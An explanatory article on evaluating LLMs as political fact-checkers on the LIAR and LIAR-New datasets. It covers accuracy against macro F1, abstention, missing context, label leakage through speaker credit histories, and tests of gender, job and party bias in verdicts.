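GPT-4's overall accuracy is 81.2 percent on LIAR-New, compared with 66.5 percent on LIAR, but 1,663 of LIAR-New's 1,957 statements, or 85.0 percent, are on the "false" side (359 Pants on Fire, 1,067 False and 237 Mostly False). A program that always answered "false" would be more accurate than both models.

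A program that always answers "false" has a macro F1 of about 46, because its F1 for the true statements is zero. GPT-4 scores 68.8. Its accuracy and macro F1 together imply that it recognised about 85 percent of the false statements and 60 percent of the true ones, and that its "true" answers were right only about two times in five. True statements are so rare in this dataset that the false statements GPT-4 mistook for true outnumbered the true ones it recognised.

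GPT-4 did best on Possible statements and worst on Impossible ones, as one would expect of a program that draws on facts about the claim. RoBERTa-large was least accurate on Hard statements and most accurate on Impossible ones, where it beat GPT-4 by 12.6 points. The annotators had decided that the Impossible statements could not be judged from their words alone, so RoBERTa-large must have relied on a shortcut, which is some other feature of the wording that tends to go with a rating, such as the topic or the tone. The excess of false statements does not fully explain this result, because a program that always answers "false" has a macro F1 of at most 50 in any group, and RoBERTa-large scored 71.5.

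PolitiFact's choice of what to check creates patterns that a program can learn. For example, LIAR's validation file lists 172 past ratings for chain emails, not counting any rated True, and 159 of them are on the "false" side. A program that learned to recognise the style of a chain email would do well on them without understanding their content. This shortcut would stop working on material chosen differently. Pelrine and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, trained on LIAR, on English articles from a collection that draws on 20 fact-checking sites. With four labels, it scored 47.5 percent, compared with 67.8 percent for GPT-4.

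The researchers read GPT-4's explanations for 100 Impossible statements, half of which it had judged correctly. When GPT-4 was right, it had often relied on general plausibility or assumed that the statement was about the United States. It took "There are 63 million abortions a year in this country" to be about the United States, which was a good guess because PolitiFact mostly covers American politics. The same assumption would mislead someone checking a claim from another country. In many of the wrong cases, GPT-4 noted in its explanation that context was missing but had to give a verdict anyway. A few errors came from images it could not see. It gave a score of 70 out of 100 to a claim about images of a polar bear and the Greenland ice sheet, which PolitiFact rated False, apparently assuming that the images showed what the claim described.

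### The same statements in French

Two of the researchers, both native French speakers, translated all of LIAR-New into French by hand, and GPT-4 judged the translations with the prompt still in English. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 81.2 to 80.5 percent, but its macro F1 fell from 68.8 to 61.8.

GPT-4's weaker French probably explains part of the drop. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the language also changes the context the model assumes. In an English sentence, "the president" most likely means the American president, while in a French one it may mean the president of France. If this is right, the drop should be smallest for Possible statements, which leave little to guess. When GPT-4 gave a score from 0 to 100, macro F1 did fall less on Possible statements (1.6 points) than on Impossible ones (3.5). But with the 0-or-1 prompt it fell more on Possible statements (7.6 points) than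 on Impossible ones (5.0), so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

GPT-4 also refused to answer more often in French. With the 0-to-100 prompt, it gave no score for 107 of the French statements, 92 of which were labeled Impossible or Hard. It refused only one of the same statements in English.

### Letting the model decline

GPT-4 sometimes answered "0.5" when the prompt asked for 0 or 1. So Pelrine and colleagues wrote a version of the prompt that told the model to answer 0.5 if it was uncertain or the statement lacked context, and not to make assumptions. An answer of 0.5 counts as an *abstention*.

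A model that may abstain needs two scores: *coverage*, the share of statements it answers, and accuracy on those statements alone. Selective prediction is the study of the trade-off between the two, and *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) applies it to fact-checking. On LIAR-New, GPT-4 declined to answer 906 statements.

| Group | Statements | Declined | Share declined | Answered | Accuracy on those answered |
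|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 927 | 248 | 27% | 679 | 94.4% |
| Hard | 581 | 352 | 61% | 229 | 86.5% |
| Impossible | 449 | 306 | 68% | 143 | 91.4% |
| All | 1,957 | 906 | 46% | 1,051 | 92.3% |

GPT-4 gave verdicts on 1,051 of the 1,957 statements, or 54 percent. It declined to judge 306 of the 449 statements that annotators had labeled Impossible, about two and a half times the rate at which it declined Possible ones, so it was clearly responding to missing context. But it still gave verdicts on the other 143, which the annotators thought nobody could judge, and it declined 248 that they thought anyone with the facts could judge. It may have declined some of those 248 because it lacked the knowledge, since the statements were newer than most of its training data.

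The jump in accuracy from 81.2 to 92.3 percent makes the gain look larger than it is, because the two figures cover different statements. Counting verdicts gives a clearer picture. When GPT-4 had to answer everything, it got about 1,589 statements right and 368 wrong. When it could abstain, it got about 970 right and 81 wrong. Abstaining prevented 287 wrong verdicts and cost 619 right ones. Suppose that a right verdict is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and an abstention is worth nothing. Then abstaining is better when

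970 − 81c > 1,589 − 368c, which means c > 619 / 287 ≈ 2.2

A newsroom that would rather publish nothing than a false accusation would probably set c far above 2.2. Someone using the model to sort a long queue of claims before a human checks them might set it lower, and would do better if the model gave a verdict on every claim.

On the original LIAR, GPT-4 declined to judge 914 of 1,267 test statements and got 82.2 percent of the rest right. When it had to judge every statement, it got 66.5 percent right. If abstaining earns no credit and no penalty, it gives a better score only when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 times what a right answer gains. Abstaining is easier to justify here than on a dataset where forced answers are wrong less often, but it leaves 72 percent of the statements without a verdict. Pelrine and colleagues think that many of the 914 are Impossible, though nobody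 has labelled them.

Research from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether models abstain when they should. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested six language models on checking scientific claims against evidence. Accuracy varied only modestly between models, but abstaining when confidence was low cut the error rate substantially while the models still answered a moderate share of the claims. However, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites findings that large models tend to answer wrongly rather than abstain when the context is insufficient, and that a model's stated confidence is not a reliable signal.

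*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* tested models on PolitiFact claims and let them answer "not enough information", which they typically did for fewer than 10 percent of claims. The models also received PolitiFact summaries, and the right summary was among them for 97 percent of claims, so they seldom had a reason to abstain. But they often failed to abstain even when the right summary was missing.

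### Supplying what is missing

A model that lacks context can abstain, which leaves the user without an answer, or ask for the missing information. Orlovskiy, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection*, examined the 1,030 Hard and Impossible statements in LIAR-New and identified the most important missing information in each. Five categories covered 97.2 percent of the statements: the speaker or person, the location, the subject, the date, and evidence such as a photo or video.

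A web search can often identify an unnamed law, but the statement must contain enough detail to search with. For a sample of 100 statements, three of the researchers judged whether to look for the missing information on the web or ask the user. They chose to ask the user for 94 percent of the statements that referred to an image or recording, 77 percent of those with a missing location and 55 percent of those with a missing speaker.

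The researchers then simulated the conversation with two copies of GPT-4. The first chose the most important piece of missing information and asked one question about it. The second played the user, answering from PolitiFact's article but giving only details a real user would probably know. The first copy then gave its verdict or abstained. For comparison, they also tried filling in the speaker, location and date for every statement.

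| Method | Share given a verdict | Accuracy on those | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose true or false | 93.5% | 79.4% | 56.5 |
| May abstain, no added context | 16.7% | 91.3% | 71.8 |
| May abstain, speaker, location and date filled in | 20.1% | 91.8% | 79.6 |
| May abstain, one question answered | 22.7% | 91.0% | 85.4 |

Context improved GPT-4's verdicts, especially on the rare true statements, which is why macro F1 rose while accuracy stayed flat. But asking a question only raised the number of statements with a verdict from about 172 to about 234, leaving more than three-quarters of the group unresolved. Judging a statement often requires knowing who spoke, where and when, but it also requires knowing the facts.

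One targeted answer also worked better than a full set of details. GPT-4 called a claim about the Ukrainian president's Florida mansion false once it was told that the president was Volodymyr Zelenskyy, but it abstained when given a longer list of names, places and dates. The simulated user is a weak point of the experiment because it had access to the fact-checker's article, whereas a real person who has just seen a post may not know who "the president" is either.

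GPT-4 answered only 17 percent of these 1,030 statements without added context, although it had answered 372 of them, or 36 percent, in the earlier study. The two prompts were worded slightly differently, and the model version may also have changed.

Another approach is to rewrite the statement before judging it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs a model to make each claim stand alone by replacing pronouns with names and adding the time and place if the source gives them. Because a rewrite can only restore what the source contains, *TriQua* (2026) counts an unclear reference as an error only if the source text would have resolved it. By that test, the unclear "I" in "I said no to these big bank bailouts" is a fault in how LIAR stores the statement, because Doggett's ad made the speaker obvious.

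*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) calls judgments about "sufficient" context subjective and hard to apply consistently, and proposes testing whether the missing context changes the outcome of the fact-check. A statement about "this country" would have enough context if every plausible reading led to the same verdict. For LIAR-New, this test could replace many of the judgments on which annotators disagreed.

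*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a Japanese benchmark that attaches a reference time to each of 1,913 claims, so that each label applies as of that date. The claims come from language models' answers to 85 questions, 46 percent of which have correct answers that can change over time. Giving the fact-checking models the reference time changed the scores of some but not others. Adding the question and the full answer that each claim came from lowered the scores of all four open models tested.

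## Using a speaker's past ratings as evidence about a new statement

Knowing who spoke can settle what a statement means. It also lets a program look up how the speaker's earlier statements were rated and use that record as evidence about the new one. In *Credibility-based Fake News Detection*, Sitaula, Mohan and colleagues (2019) analysed public collections of fake news and concluded that information about sources and authors, such as an author's history of association with fake news, can be a strong indicator of credibility. LIAR includes a record of this kind, called the speaker's credit history.

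### How the credit history gives away the label

Wang gives Mitt Romney's credit history as {19, 32, 34, 58, 33}, from Pants on Fire up to Mostly True, for a total of 176 ratings. Of these, 85, or 48 percent, are on the "false" side of the two-way cut. The history leaves out True ratings, so the share among all of Romney's rated statements could be lower. If he had 50 True ratings, it would be 85 out of 226, or 38 percent.

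The released data file lists the counts in a different order from the paper. *The extended LIAR dataset for fact-checking and fake news detection*, the notes that accompany LIAR-PLUS, repeats the column description from the original release: barely true, false, half true, mostly true, pants on fire. In that order, Romney's counts are 34, 32, 58, 33 and 19. A programmer who relied on the paper's order would give Romney 34 Pants on Fire ratings instead of 19.

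The file's order also confirms that two column names are swapped in the Texas record in Buchholz's table. Roberto Alonzo's single rating is in the false column, so his "history" consists only of the statement being judged.

This is *label leakage*, meaning that the input contains the label. If a speaker has only one rated statement, the history reveals its label completely. A 1 in the half-true column means that the label is "half-true", and five zeros mean that it is "true", since True has no column. For a speaker with two or three ratings, the history narrows the choice to a few labels. For a prolific speaker, it reveals very little. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (Oshikawa, Qian and Wang, 2018) prints a record for Rick Perry with counts of 30, 30, 42, 23 and 18, a total of 143, so adding or removing one statement hardly changes his profile.

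Wang's remedy, subtracting the current statement from the speaker's counts, works for Alonzo but creates a subtler leak for Perry. After subtraction, Perry's counts are 30, 30, 41, 23, 18 for a Half True statement and 30, 29, 42, 23, 18 for a False one. A model trained on enough of Perry's statements could learn the usual totals and identify the label from whichever count is one lower than usual.

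A safer history would count only the ratings that PolitiFact published before the one in question. LIAR has no dates, but its ID numbers are a rough substitute. Pelrine and colleagues collected PolitiFact's articles numbered 21300 to 23300, which dated from late September 2021 to mid-November 2022, so the numbers appear to be chronological. For each statement, a researcher could count the speaker's labels with lower ID numbers. This would also restore the missing True ratings, though it would omit any ratings not in LIAR.

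### How much the history added to scores

Wang tested the metadata one field at a time, by giving the network the statement and a single extra field.

| Input to the network | Accuracy, validation set | Accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 26.0% | 27.0% |
| Statement and subject | 26.3% | 23.5% |
| Statement and speaker | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Statement and job | 27.0% | 25.8% |
| Statement and state | 24.6% | 25.6% |
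| Statement and party | 25.9% | 24.8% |
| Statement and venue | 25.1% | 24.3% |
| Statement and credit history | 24.6% | 24.1% |
| Statement and all fields | 24.7% | 27.4% |

Adding any one field lowered the test score. Adding all of them raised it by 0.4 points, or about five of the 1,283 statements. On the validation set, the speaker's name helped most, and adding all the fields lowered the score by 1.3 points. The two sets disagree so much that the differences are probably due to chance. Wang concluded that metadata brings "significant improvements", but the table does not support that.

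Later systems gained far more from the credit history. *Fake News Detection Through Multi-Perspective Speaker Profiles* (Long, Lu and colleagues, 2017) used a network that reads a sentence word by word. The speaker's profile was an extra input and also influenced how much weight the network gave each word. Without a profile, the network labelled 25.5 percent of the test statements correctly. Adding party, location and job title raised this to 27.9 percent, half a point above Wang's best score. Adding credit history alone raised it to 38.5 percent, and adding all four fields raised it to 41.5 percent. Six years later, GPT-4 scored 28.1 percent on the six-way task from the statement alone.

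Kirilin and Strube (2018), in *Exploiting a speaker's credibility to detect fake news*, replaced LIAR's record of speakers' past ratings with a larger one of their own, *Speaker2Credit*. It has a count for each of the six ratings, including True, and a program looks up each speaker by name, job, party and state. In a table by Oshikawa and colleagues, the change raised accuracy from 41.5 to 45.7 percent. (Their text calls this a 21 percent improvement, which does not match the table.) They also report that the network gave more weight to the speaker's credit than to the statement.

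Hu, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-depth Graph Convolutional Networks for Fake News Detection*, linked similar news items into a network and reported beating five earlier methods on LIAR. Pelrine and colleagues cite this paper and work by Long and colleagues for the finding that credit history improved scores significantly while most other metadata did not.

The pattern continued after 2019. In *Detecting Fake News with Capsule Neural Networks* (Goldani, Momtazi and Safabakhsh, 2020), party, state and job title gave test scores of 24 to 25 percent, while credit history gave 39.5 percent. The same researchers' *X-CapsNet For Fake News Detection* (2023) reached 41.8 percent with a newer language model, the speaker's history and simple features such as word counts.

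These gains count as evidence about past ratings only if the researchers removed the current one.

| System | Test accuracy without LIAR's history | Test accuracy with a speaker history | Removal of the current rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 27.0% | 24.1% | Wang tells users to do it |
| Long and colleagues | 25.5% | 38.5% | Not mentioned |
| Kirilin and Strube | not given | 41.5% with LIAR's history, 45.7% with Speaker2Credit | Not mentioned in the dataset's description |
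| Hu and colleagues | not given in the abstract | not given in the abstract | Not mentioned in the abstract |
| Goldani and colleagues (2020) | not given | 39.5% | Not mentioned |

Not mentioning a step is different from skipping it, so the table cannot prove that any of these systems used leaked labels. But a rough calculation shows that leakage could explain the whole gain. Suppose that the network of Long and colleagues got every statement right when its speaker had only one rating, and did no better than before on the rest. If *s* is the share of statements by such speakers, then

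100*s* + 25.5(1 − *s*) = 38.5, which gives *s* ≈ 0.17

That is about 2,240 of LIAR's 12,836 statements. Long and colleagues count 3,341 speakers, so two-thirds of them would need to have only one rating. This is plausible given that a few politicians have more than a hundred each. The true number of single-rating speakers could be lower, because the ratings of speakers with two or three also leak part of the answer.

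Speaker history also has limited predictive value when it doesn't leak the answer. A program given only Romney's record would do best to answer Half True every time, and would be right for at most 58 of 176 statements, or 33 percent. For Perry the figure is 42 of 143, or 29 percent. Including the True ratings missing from both totals would lower these figures. To average 38.5 percent, a program would need most other speakers to be much more predictable than these two, or its input would need to reveal the answers. Leakage more likely explains most of the gain, and it also explains why Wang, who knew about the problem, found none.

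### Three premises

Even if these scores are unreliable, an honest history might still be useful evidence. The case for it rests on three premises:

1. Past ratings predict future ratings.
2. Past ratings reflect what the speaker usually says.
3. What a speaker usually says counts for or against each new statement.

Past ratings are strong evidence about a new statement only when nearly all of them fall on one side. More than nine in ten of the ratings in LIAR's history for chain emails are on the "false" side, so guessing "false" for the next chain email will usually match PolitiFact's rating. The share is 48 percent for Romney and 55 percent for Perry, before counting any True ratings. Histories this evenly divided give a program almost no help in predicting which side the next statement will fall on. "Chain email" is a type of message with many unknown authors, so the most predictive of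 these three records does not describe a speaker.

### What selection does to a record

The weakest premise is that ratings reflect a speaker's usual accuracy, because PolitiFact picks claims that look wrong or misleading. Suppose a politician makes 1,000 checkable claims, 100 of which are false. A fact-checker examines 20 percent of the false claims and 2 percent of the true ones, and rates them all correctly. About 53 percent of the rated claims would be false, compared with 10 percent of all the politician's checkable claims.

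| | Claims made | Share examined | Claims in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| True | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 38 |

The record has 20 false claims out of 38, or 53 percent, although the politician's real rate is 10 percent. No rating is wrong. The whole distortion comes from the choice of what to check, and a simple formula gives its size:

odds of false in the record = odds of false in all claims × (share of false claims examined / share of true claims examined)

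The real odds of a false claim to a true one are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The fact-checker is ten times as likely to examine a false claim as a true one, so the odds in the record are 10 to 9. Anyone who knew the factor of ten could divide the record's odds by it to recover the real rate. But finding that factor would mean checking a random sample of everything the politician said, and that sample would already give an estimate of the real rate without the record.

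If the factor were the same for everybody, speakers' records could still rank them. A second politician with 50 false claims in 1,000 would have 10 false and 19 true claims in the record, or 34 percent false, and would rightly look more accurate than the first. However, PolitiFact examines some speakers more closely than others, such as those in the party in power. If it examined 40 percent of the second politician's false claims, the record would contain 20 false and 19 true claims, or 51 percent false. The two politicians would look almost equally unreliable, though one makes twice as many false claims as the other. Comparisons between parties have the same problem.

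This problem doesn't show up in a test on LIAR, because PolitiFact chose the test statements in the same way as the statements in the history. For a claim that PolitiFact has decided to check, 53 percent is the right estimate of the chance that it is false. A program that called everything the first politician said false would be right 20 times out of 38 on the benchmark, but only 100 times out of 1,000 on the politician's speeches.

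How much this matters depends on where people use the program. Pelrine and colleagues note that LIAR-New, in which most statements are false, could resemble a service whose users mostly ask about statements they already suspect. A speaker's past ratings would be less misleading there, as long as users suspected the same kinds of claims as PolitiFact's editors. The ratings would be badly misleading in a tool that checks every line of a debate.

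### From a tendency to a single statement

The last premise is sound as a matter of probability. Thorne and Vlachos (2018), in *Automated Fact Checking*, point out that details about a speaker do not supply evidence for or against the claim, but can act as a *prior*, an estimate of how likely a claim is to be true before anyone examines it. The standard rule for updating a prior is

odds of false after the evidence = odds of false before × (chance of finding this evidence if the claim is false / chance of finding it if the claim is true)

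Suppose a checker finds an official report that supports one of the first politician's claims. The table compares two kinds of support, one that turns up 20 times as often for true claims as for false ones and one that turns up only twice as often.

| Starting estimate that the claim is false | After strong support | After weak support |
|---|---|---|
| 53%, from the record | 5.3% | 36% |
| 10%, the real rate | 0.6% | 5.3% |

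With strong support, the claim is very probably true whichever estimate the checker starts from. With weak support, the checker who trusted the record still puts the chance that the claim is false above one in three, although the right figure is about one in twenty. The record therefore has the most influence, and an error in it does the most harm, when there is little other evidence.

A speaker's tendency may have little to do with whether a particular claim is true. In a radio interview, Perry said that building a wall on the border with Mexico would take "literally years". More than half of the ratings in Perry's credit history are on the "false" side, yet PolitiFact rated this statement True. Its truth depends on the length of the border and the pace of construction, whoever says it. Thorne and Vlachos make a similar point about programs that judge a claim by how well it fits a database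 of known facts, since an unlikely claim can still be true. They add that improbable but believable claims most need checking because they are more likely to spread widely.

### Leaving the speaker out, and the case for reputation

Pelrine and colleagues dropped all of LIAR's metadata and gave their models only the statements. Their main reason was that a politician may have a bad credit history because PolitiFact checked a few controversial false statements and ignored many uncontroversial true ones. A model that learned from such histories could do well on LIAR and then fail elsewhere, even on speakers it had seen in training. They also pointed out that someone who is not famous, such as the owner of a new social media account, has no credit history. Long and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation and therefore considered their results without the history more important. Pelrine and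 colleagues also said that using the history could "introduce ethical issues", but did not specify any. An obvious one is that a person with a bad record would need better evidence than other people to be believed when telling the truth.

People often judge a claim by the speaker's reputation, and it is sensible to do so. A voter who hears a claim about the state budget usually has no time to look it up, so if the speaker has often been wrong about budgets, it is reasonable to be doubtful. A program that leaves out the speaker's record loses this useful information. A human listener may also know things that LIAR's five counts of a speaker's past ratings leave out, such as which subjects the speaker gets wrong and what the speaker stands to gain.

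This is a better reason for voters to rely on reputation than for fact-checks to do so. Voters fall back on reputation because nobody has checked the claim, and a fact-check is useful because it supplies the missing information. If the verdict already includes the speaker's reputation, a reader who then applies the same reputation counts it twice. Suppose a speaker's record gives odds of 3 to 1 that a claim is false, and the program finds no other evidence. It reports a 75 percent chance that the claim is false. A reader who takes this for the result of research, and who also distrusts the speaker to the same degree, multiplies 3 by 3 and gets odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent, though neither the program nor the reader has any evidence beyond the speaker's record. A language model that sees a poster's earlier false ratings could lead readers to the same double counting.

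A program could reach its verdict without using the speaker's past ratings, then show those ratings next to it. It could also use the ratings to decide which claims to check first, since a wrong guess there wastes only a little time. But this second use would make future ratings a less reliable record of the speaker's accuracy. A fact-checker who searched harder for false claims by speakers with bad records would find more of them, and those records would get worse even if the speakers had not become less accurate.

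## When the speaker's identity changes the verdict on the same words

A speaker's identity can also change a model's verdict even when that identity has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Given the statement "President Abraham Lincoln tried to arm the slaves", GPT-4.1 Mini answered "false" when the speaker was a "Judge" or a "Female Judge" and "true" when the speaker was a "Male Judge".

This example comes from *Unequal Verdicts*, a gender-bias study by Chalehchaleh and colleagues. They used a *counterfactual test*, in which researchers keep the statement fixed, change only the *speaker cue* (what the model is told about the speaker) and compare the verdicts. *Veracity Bias and Beyond* (2025) describes the same kind of test outside politics, in which a model marks identical solutions to a problem attributed to people from different demographic groups.

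### Measuring a change of verdict

Suppose a model judges 1,000 statements twice, once with a man's job title attached and once with a woman's.

| Verdict with the man's title | Verdict with the woman's title | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 480 |
| False | False | 400 |
| False | True | 70 |
| True | False | 50 |

The *flip rate* is the share of statements whose verdict changes, here (70 + 50) / 1,000 = 12 percent. The *directional effect* is the difference between the two kinds of flip, here (70 − 50) / 1,000 = 2 percentage points, so the model calls statements false slightly more often when a man makes them. A model could have a high flip rate and no directional effect if its flips in the two directions cancelled out.

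Some flips would happen even if the model ignored the title. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce "true" on one run and "false" on the next. If a model answers "false" to a statement with probability p, whatever the speaker cue, then

chance that two verdicts differ = 2p(1 − p)

For p = 0.95 this is 9.5 percent, so a fairly steady model could produce most of the 12 percent above by chance. The *noise floor* is the share of verdicts that change when nothing relevant does. Researchers can measure it by sending the same prompt twice, or by changing an irrelevant detail, such as the speaker's star sign. Changing the star sign also picks up any effect of rewording the prompt. Random flips go both ways about equally often, so they distort the flip rate far more than they distort the directional effect.

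### Gendered job titles on LIAR

Chalehchaleh and colleagues took the LIAR statements that list a job for the speaker and wrote a neutral, a male and a female version of each title, such as "Congress Member", "Congressman" and "Congresswoman". A language model drafted the versions and people checked them all. The researchers removed groups, non-persons, titles without a natural neutral form and cases that gave away the speaker's gender, which left 8,243 statements. They tested GPT-4.1 Mini and five small open-weight models, told each to answer only TRUE or FALSE, and ran each model on the statements five times.

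Every model gave some statements different verdicts under the three titles, from 9.79 percent of statements for Qwen-3 14B to 35.13 percent for Llama-3.2 3B. These shares are higher than the flip rates for any single pair of titles, which were 5.8 to 7.1 percent for Qwen-3 14B and 23.1 to 23.6 percent for Llama-3.2 3B. When three true-or-false verdicts disagree, one differs from the other two and creates a flip in two of the three pairs, so each share is half the sum of the model's three flip rates.

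The directional effects were much smaller.

| Model | Extra "false" verdicts for men compared with women | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.3 points | 0.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 2.3 points | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 2.2 points | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.3 points | not statistically significant |
| Qwen-3 14B | −0.7 points | 0.04 |
| Phi-4 14B | −0.8 points | 0.04 |

Cohen's d divides a difference by the typical spread of the data, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. The largest effect in the study was 0.17, where Gemma-3 12B called statements false more often under a male title than under a neutral one. Three models judged men slightly more harshly, and two judged women very slightly more harshly.

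The researchers attribute the flips to gender, but their design does not separate gender from chance. They used each model's default settings and a different random seed for each run, so verdicts could vary even when the prompt did not. If a model gives its usual verdict with probability p, the chance that three versions of a prompt do not all get the same verdict is 3p(1 − p). A model unaffected by the titles that gave its usual verdict 96.6 percent of the time would therefore flip on 9.9 percent of statements, about the same as Qwen-3 14B. At 86.5 percent, it would flip on 35 percent, the same as Llama-3.2 3B. Comparing verdicts on the same prompt across the five runs would show how often they flip by chance, but the study reports only averages and spreads, so its flip rates are upper limits on the effect of gender.

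The difference between the two directions of change is better evidence that the speaker's title affects the verdict. When the title changed from male to female, Llama-3.2 3B changed about 12.9 percent of its verdicts from false to true and 10.7 percent from true to false. Chance could easily explain changes of 10.7 percent in each direction, but it is unlikely to explain the 2.2-point difference, which was statistically significant.

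GPT-4.1 Mini's results also differ from chance. If the titles made no difference, each of the three versions would be the odd one out equally often. But the neutral title was the odd one out for 7.42 percent of statements, the male title for 3.01 percent and the female title for 3.47 percent. The researchers suggest that safety training makes the model more consistent when a prompt mentions gender. A simpler possibility is that "Male Judge" and "Female Judge" are both unusual phrases that resemble each other more than either resembles "Judge". In that case, the unusual wording rather than gender would explain some of the flips.

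In five of the six models, the verdicts also varied more for true statements than for false ones, by 1.6 to 8.0 points. The researchers think gender matters more when a claim has no obvious sign of being false. Chance could produce the same pattern if the models were less sure about true statements.

Changing the speaker's title can also change what a statement claims. In one of the study's examples, GPT-4.1 Mini judged "Everything I have said (on the campaign trail) has been factually accurate" false for a "Former President" and a "Former Male President" but true for a "Former Female President". The United States has never had a woman as president, so the last title describes either a foreign leader or nobody. The word "I" then refers to a different person, and the model is judging a different claim. The researchers removed statements that revealed the speaker's gender but kept first-person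 statements, including two of the four examples they print. The Lincoln example doesn't have this problem. Repeating the study without first-person statements would show how much the problem matters.

### A poster's job, star sign and favourite colour

AlDahoul and Zaki showed models a PolitiFact claim as a social-media post, with a short profile of an invented poster. They randomly varied the poster's job (line cook or accountant, for example), age, gender, origin and education. To measure the noise floor, they also randomly varied details that have no bearing on whether the claim is true: favourite colour, star sign, favourite season and pet.

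Most of the tests used the probabilities that the model assigned to "True" and "False" as its next word instead of sampled answers, which removes the randomness of sampling. The *job gap* is the difference in the probability of "False" between posters with lower-status and higher-status jobs, measured in probit units. A gap of 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points when the two answers are nearly equally likely.

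The study used 1,792 claims to compare models from six families before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a program that continues text into an assistant. The job gap rose by 0.021 in Tülu-3 70B and 0.023 in OLMo-2 32B, each a little under one percentage point. Only these two models' developers used the Tülu-3 recipe, an openly published set of training steps and data. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B started from the same base model as Tülu-3 70B, but its job gap changed by only −0.002 after Meta's own post-training. This difference is good evidence that the recipe caused the increase.

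The researchers used the irrelevant details to judge whether such small effects were meaningful. Earlier in the project, training had shifted a model's reaction to a favourite-colour emoji by up to 0.029, as much as it shifted the reaction to jobs. They therefore counted a job effect only if it was larger than the typical shift for colours, star signs, seasons and pets. The effects in Tülu-3 70B and OLMo-2 32B passed this test, though OLMo-2's only narrowly. The OLMo-2 effect also appeared in two earlier runs on separate sets of claims, at 0.043 and 0.033.

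The researchers also used a *positive control*, a cue that should change the model's answers, to check that their method could detect an effect. To pass, a model had to be more likely to answer "False" when the poster's profile listed two earlier posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Without this check, a model that ignored the profile would seem unbiased. Gemma 3 27B failed in one of two profile formats, so the researchers excluded its result.

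To find out when the effect arose, the researchers examined OLMo-2 at four points in its training. At every point, a simple program could read the poster's job from the model's internal state almost perfectly, so training had not taught the model to detect jobs. They then pushed the internal state in the direction that distinguishes lower-status from higher-status jobs. This made "True" more likely in the base model, but "False" more likely after *supervised fine-tuning*, when the model learns from example conversations. They first saw this reversal on 400 claims, then wrote down their prediction and confirmed it on 400 new ones.

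They could not find what in the training material caused it. Of the 866,138 example conversations, only 57 attributed a claim to someone with a named lower-status job, and no source of conversations paired such jobs with doubtful replies. The effect on verdicts was also smaller than "suspicion" suggests. At each stage, about 2 percent of pairs of posters who differed only in job got different verdicts. Before training, these differences favoured lower-status posters by 0.9 points, and afterwards they roughly cancelled out, so the model's verdicts mainly lost a slight leniency towards those posters.

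AlDahoul and Zaki then sent 800 claims to the seven commercial models they had also tested for accuracy. They paired each claim with four invented posters and gave each poster four jobs, two lower-status and two higher-status. Because probabilities are not available for most of these models, the researchers asked for a rating from 0 (certainly true) to 100 (certainly false), and separately for a one-word verdict.

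| Model | Change in rating for a lower-status job | 95 percent interval | Change in share of "false" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.14 | −0.42 to +0.14 | −0.48 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.12 | −0.36 to +0.12 | −0.81 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.62 | −0.95 to −0.29 | −1.07 points |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.71 | −1.45 to −0.01 | −0.62 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.20 | −0.67 to +0.28 | −0.36 points |
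| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.08 | −0.44 to +0.60 | 0.00 points |
| GPT-4o | read from probabilities | slightly below zero | −0.44 points |

None of the seven models rated claims as more likely to be false when the poster had a lower-status job, and the intervals rule out any such effect larger than 0.6 points out of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more lenient towards lower-status posters, the only result that remained statistically significant after correction for testing seven models.

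The positive control makes this absence of bias more convincing because it shows that all the models were using the profile. Two earlier false posts raised the ratings by 1.3 to 7.0 points and also raised GPT-4o's probability of answering "False". But the one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed even for posters with a bad record, so the ratings are the only informative test for these three models.

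The study also accidentally measured a noise floor, because the researchers submitted the Claude models' verdict prompts twice. The two runs agreed on 96 to 97 percent of verdicts, so 3 to 4 percent changed even though the prompts were identical. These models are newer than the ones Chalehchaleh and colleagues tested, and the prompts differ, so this figure cannot simply be subtracted from the earlier flip rates. But it is more than half of the lowest flip rate they reported for any pair of titles.

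### Party labels

In a secondary test, AlDahoul and Zaki used 552 politically neutral claims and labeled some posters "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican". Neutral claims matter here because a Republican and a Democrat may mean different things by the same partisan slogan, which could justify different verdicts.

Post-training made Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B harder on posts labeled Republican than on posts labeled Democratic, by 0.021 and 0.064 probit units respectively. It made OLMo-2 32B harder on posts labeled Democratic, by 0.024 units. Llama-3.1 and Tülu-3 share a base model, so the direction here seems to depend on the base model rather than the post-training recipe. Three model families also called posts labeled Democratic false less often than posts with no party label. The researchers suggest that models may react to someone disclosing a party, whichever party it is.

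The largest of these effects is about 2.5 percentage points, and the test does not cover claims on which the parties disagree. It does isolate the effect of the label, whereas the finding that Grok and similar assistants rate Republicans' posts as less accurate comes from comparing posts with different content. AlDahoul and Zaki also list Zhanar Lamasheva's October 2026 code repository, which swaps party labels on LIAR claims.

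### Speakers who say something unexpected

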